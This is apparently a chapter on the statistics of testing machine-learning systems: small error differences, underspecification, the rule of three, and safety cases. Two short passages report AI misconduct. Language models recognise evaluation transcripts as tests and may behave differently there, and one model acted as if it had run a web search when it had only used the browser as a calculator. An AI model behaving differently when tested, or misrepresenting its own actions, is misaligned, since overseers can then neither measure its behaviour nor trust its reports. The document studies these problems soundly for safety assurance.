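Equal test scores don't show that an engineer loses nothing by choosing an ensemble over a Bayesian network because it is simpler. The errors that matter most in a car or a hospital are rare, and an ordinary test set contains few of them or none.

### Differences too small to detect

Suppose one network is wrong on 1.0% of inputs and another on 1.1%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means about 100 errors against 110, and chance alone typically moves each count by about 10. The number of test cases needed for each network is roughly

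n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 1.0% and 1.1%, n is about 163,000. With 10,000 images each, the smallest error rate one could reliably tell from 1.0% is about 1.4%, so a network that makes 40% more errors can pass as equal.

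Testing both networks on the same images helps because only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If those make up 0.5% of the total, about 39,000 images are enough.

This calculation compares two finished networks. Comparing two methods is harder, because training the same network again gives a different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

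The choice of training examples adds more variation. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on five regression datasets. For each training size they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method on each one. They scored the methods by how closely the whole predicted distribution matched the true value, then calculated the probability that one method was better than another on average. The table gives the probability, as a rounded percentage, that Monte Carlo dropout was better than a deep ensemble:

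| Training examples | Energy | Concrete | Yacht | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 91% | 13% | 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 84% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 94% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | – | 95% | – | 100% | 100% |

The reversal on the Energy data is probably real, since the probabilities at 50 and 200 examples are both close to certainty. Dropout seems to be better with 50 examples and the ensemble with 200. On Concrete, even 50 repetitions weren't enough to tell which was better at 200 examples.

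A single experiment is much less reliable than 50 experiments. On the synthetic data with 50 training examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues calculate that it has only a 72% chance of coming out ahead in a new experiment. Someone who trained each method once would pick the worse method more than a quarter of the time.

The networks were small and trained on at most 500 examples, so the results don't overturn comparisons made on large image collections. The results matter most for fields such as rare diseases, where labelled data are scarce and a doctor may particularly want to know how uncertain the network is.

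### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

Even if two networks' test scores are equal and measured without error, the networks may behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training population. If those networks behave differently on other data, the developer can't tell from the score which kind they have.

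They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
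| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated photographs, a copy one standard deviation above the average gets 22% right, and a copy one standard deviation below gets 17%. Ordinary accuracy did little to predict which copies would do better on the corrupted images. This is compatible with the linear relationship Abe and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy, because their networks varied widely in ordinary accuracy and these 50 hardly varied at all.

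The same problem with confidence appeared in a medical experiment, in which D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain why the ten copies' performance varied more on it.

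An underspecified training procedure produces copies of a model that fail in different ways. A developer can discover this by training several copies and comparing them on stress tests, which deliberately change the inputs in ways that matter in use. A misleading cue that improves the training score is a different problem, because every copy tends to learn it and they all fail together.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied how diagnoses for individual patients vary between models that perform equally well. Their main experiment used 1,000 networks in groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and all but two of the 1,000 were statistically indistinguishable from the best network in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on those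 starting weights ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, with one architecture) to 50% (breast ultrasound, with another).

The 50% includes every image on which even one of the 50 networks disagreed, so two networks picked at random would disagree less often. The networks also counted as "indistinguishable" partly because test data was limited, since some in the same group differed by as much as 16 points in measured accuracy. Still, a patient's diagnosis could depend on a random number. Lockfisch and colleagues found that an ensemble that referred cases to a doctor when its members disagreed was more accurate and more stable. But it couldn't detect images that all the networks got wrong.

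This may be less of a problem for larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger language models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller ones never did. But the models agreed less on infrequent words, which have fewer training examples, than on common ones.

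Deployed systems with similar test scores can also behave differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared chatbots with the same models accessed through a programming interface. The two often relied on different sources even when they gave the same answer, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

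This doesn't directly favour a principled method over a heuristic, since a Bayesian average and an ensemble can both be wrong about the new camera. But theory can help testers choose a test. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines the smallest change to a situation that would make two models disagree, even though both fit the same data. A tester who can find that change can learn more from one experiment than from thousands of ordinary examples.

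### The rule of three

For very rare failures, the main limit is the number of tests. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system with a rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

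(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same rate.

Two networks with perfect test scores can have very different failure rates. A network that fails once in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without an error. A network that fails a thousand times less often would almost certainly pass too.

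The trials also have to be independent. A car's camera records 3 million frames in 28 hours at 30 frames per second, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and all 28 hours may have been sunny. The result applies only to the tested distribution, so 3 million trials without a failure in sunshine don't put an upper bound on the failure rate in fog.

Language models pose a further difficulty because they may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether they came from tests or from real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

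### Getting more from each test

Williams and colleagues tried to make test conversations resemble real ones. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would give bad replies after release. They examined about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

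For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers could reduce. But more realistic tests would still be limited by sample size. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

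Another approach uses information from tests that the model passed. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured the probability p of a bad answer to each request, instead of recording a single pass or failure. They converted it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of requests above a high score approximately follows

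ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line, so one can fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to rarer requests. For misuse, forecasts that extended the line from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the highest measured risk 86% of the time.

The method uses a theorem to extend the range of a test a hundredfold, and the researchers could check its forecasts against larger samples. But it assumes that the requests the model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The researchers could check the second assumption at 90,000 requests, though nobody could check it at 90 billion.

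### Evidence other than testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit for aircraft software. It considers a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would have to wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

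Redundancy reduces the testing needed to show that a system is safe only if its programs can be assumed to fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails on one run in a million. If their failures are independent, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Members of an ensemble are trained on the same data, so they have even more in common than separately written programs.

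Experiments can compare redundancy with formal proof for systems that fail fairly often, but not for extremely reliable ones. For those systems, according to Butler and Finelli, the choice has to rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning".

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion through Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

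t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the odds of another thousand without one are even. For an observer to give even odds of a million failure-free hours after the same test, they must have nearly believed in the million hours before testing began. Confidence in a very low failure rate therefore has to come mostly from that earlier belief, which needs its own evidence.

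The evidence can come from sources other than a theory of the learning method. Littlewood and Strigini consider several, including simple designs, small changes to products with good records, and separate safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that simplicity matters because formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it, and an accurate reliability calculation requires few interacting parts. A neural network with millions of weights meets neither condition, whether its weights come from a posterior or from ordinary training.

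Field experience can support very strong claims when many copies have run for a long time. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence is available only after deployment, and retraining a network creates a partly new product. Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure whether two pieces of software are similar enough for the record of one to count for the other. A good record for the development method is even weaker evidence. If ten earlier products all met their target and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, or about 92%.

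With an independent safeguard, engineers have to prove less about the network. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software could not achieve a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction had to come from other equipment. Suppose a car's camera network is backed up by a radar brake. As with the two detectors in Dalrymple and colleagues' example, engineers can multiply the two miss rates only if the failures are independent. They can't establish that independence by testing, but they can point out that radar doesn't depend on light and wasn't trained on the camera's photographs. This is theoretical reasoning about physics and design, and Butler and Finelli's argument supports it just as much as it supports a derivation of the training method.

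### How doubt about assumptions limits a proof

Suppose a proof shows that a system fails with probability at most q if a set of assumptions A holds. Nothing is known about the failure rate if A is false, so the safe course is to count that case as a failure, which Littlewood and Strigini give as the conservative estimate. Then

P(failure) ≤ q × P(A) + P(not A)

If q is one in a million and there is a 5% chance that the assumptions are false, the limit is 0.00000095 + 0.05, or just over 5%. A better proof that lowers q from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the limit only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Reducing the 5% chance to 1% lowers the limit to about 1%. Once q is much smaller than the chance that the assumptions are false, work on the assumptions can lower the limit more than work on the proof.

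The 5% is the chance that the assumptions are false, in which case the proof sets no limit on the failure rate, which could be tiny or close to 100%. It doesn't mean that the system will fail once in 20 uses. The doubt also doesn't average out over many copies, because if a million cars rely on the same false assumption, all of them lose the guarantee at once.

Tests can limit the risk in the case that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 0.1% whether or not A holds. If we take that figure at face value, the risk that the proof doesn't rule out falls from 5% to 5% of 0.1%, or one in 20,000. Together, the proof and the tests give a limit about 20 times lower than the one in 1,000 supported by the tests alone.

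This works only if the tests cover the situations in which the assumptions fail. Conformal prediction's guarantee can lapse when a hospital buys a new scanner, but the hospital's earlier tests all used the old one. The new scanner then undermines both the tests and the proof, and the limit goes back to 5%.

Without records of how often a property that engineers had "proved" turns out to be false, a doubt of 5% is mostly a judgement, and a different expert might say 1% or 20%. Twenty years after submitting their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was keeping such records. The audits of privacy software by Cebere and colleagues provide some data of this kind, but only for one type of program.

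According to the same article, the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence. The 1993 paper is commonly misread as setting a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

### What standards accept as evidence

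Aviation regulators responded to the limits of testing by having developers follow and document prescribed practices for design, review and testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft of DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, which sets no required error rate because the methods for estimating one weren't trustworthy enough. They objected that good practice falls far short of demonstrating the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need.

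IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, gives statistics a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at the strictest safety level. The standard also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Newer documents for machine learning combine several kinds of evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data, design, testing and behaviour in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for similar records and a quantified bound on how well performance carries over to new data from the intended operating conditions. Such a bound involves theory, but a developer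 could try to establish one for an ensemble as well as for a Bayesian network. Neither document requires a training method derived from first principles.

A safety case can combine proofs, test results, field records and independent safeguards, each supporting a different part of its argument. For the camera network, the claim might be that the car hits an obstacle less than once in a given number of miles. The case would then need the network's measured miss rate, the radar's record, reasons to expect the two to fail separately, and a description of the roads and weather the claim covers. A reviewer who doubts one of these premises can ask how much of the claim the others still support.

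### Cheaper proofs about software

The labor that formal proof required used to be a strong reason for relying on tests. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In 2026, AI models that write machine-checkable proofs made such work take far less labor. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program won't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Verification now takes less work, which weakens one practical objection to principled methods. Many of the failures in privacy software came from code that didn't implement the proved algorithm, and easier verification could catch such mistakes before release. It helps less with mistaken assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and this description may not match reality.

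For a learned system, writing that description is often the hardest part. "This program never reads outside its memory" has an exact meaning for every input, but "this network recognises every pedestrian" does not, because nobody has a formula that separates the pixel patterns that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Engineers can prove that the code multiplies the weights correctly and still have a network that misses a person in a dark coat. Randomised smoothing doesn't solve this problem, because it can certify a wrong answer. The problem is larger for an assistant that accepts any text, since its developers would need an exact definition of a harmful reply to every possible request.

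Proofs that take less work may help most with the simple safeguards around a network. Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating a proof as evidence that a program has no faults, which is a different claim from saying that it rarely fails. Suppose a car's camera network fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that a small backup program has no faults. If the network's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. The backup might stop the car whenever radar measures an object closer than the braking distance, a rule that engineers can write down exactly. They would still have to test whether the radar detects a person.
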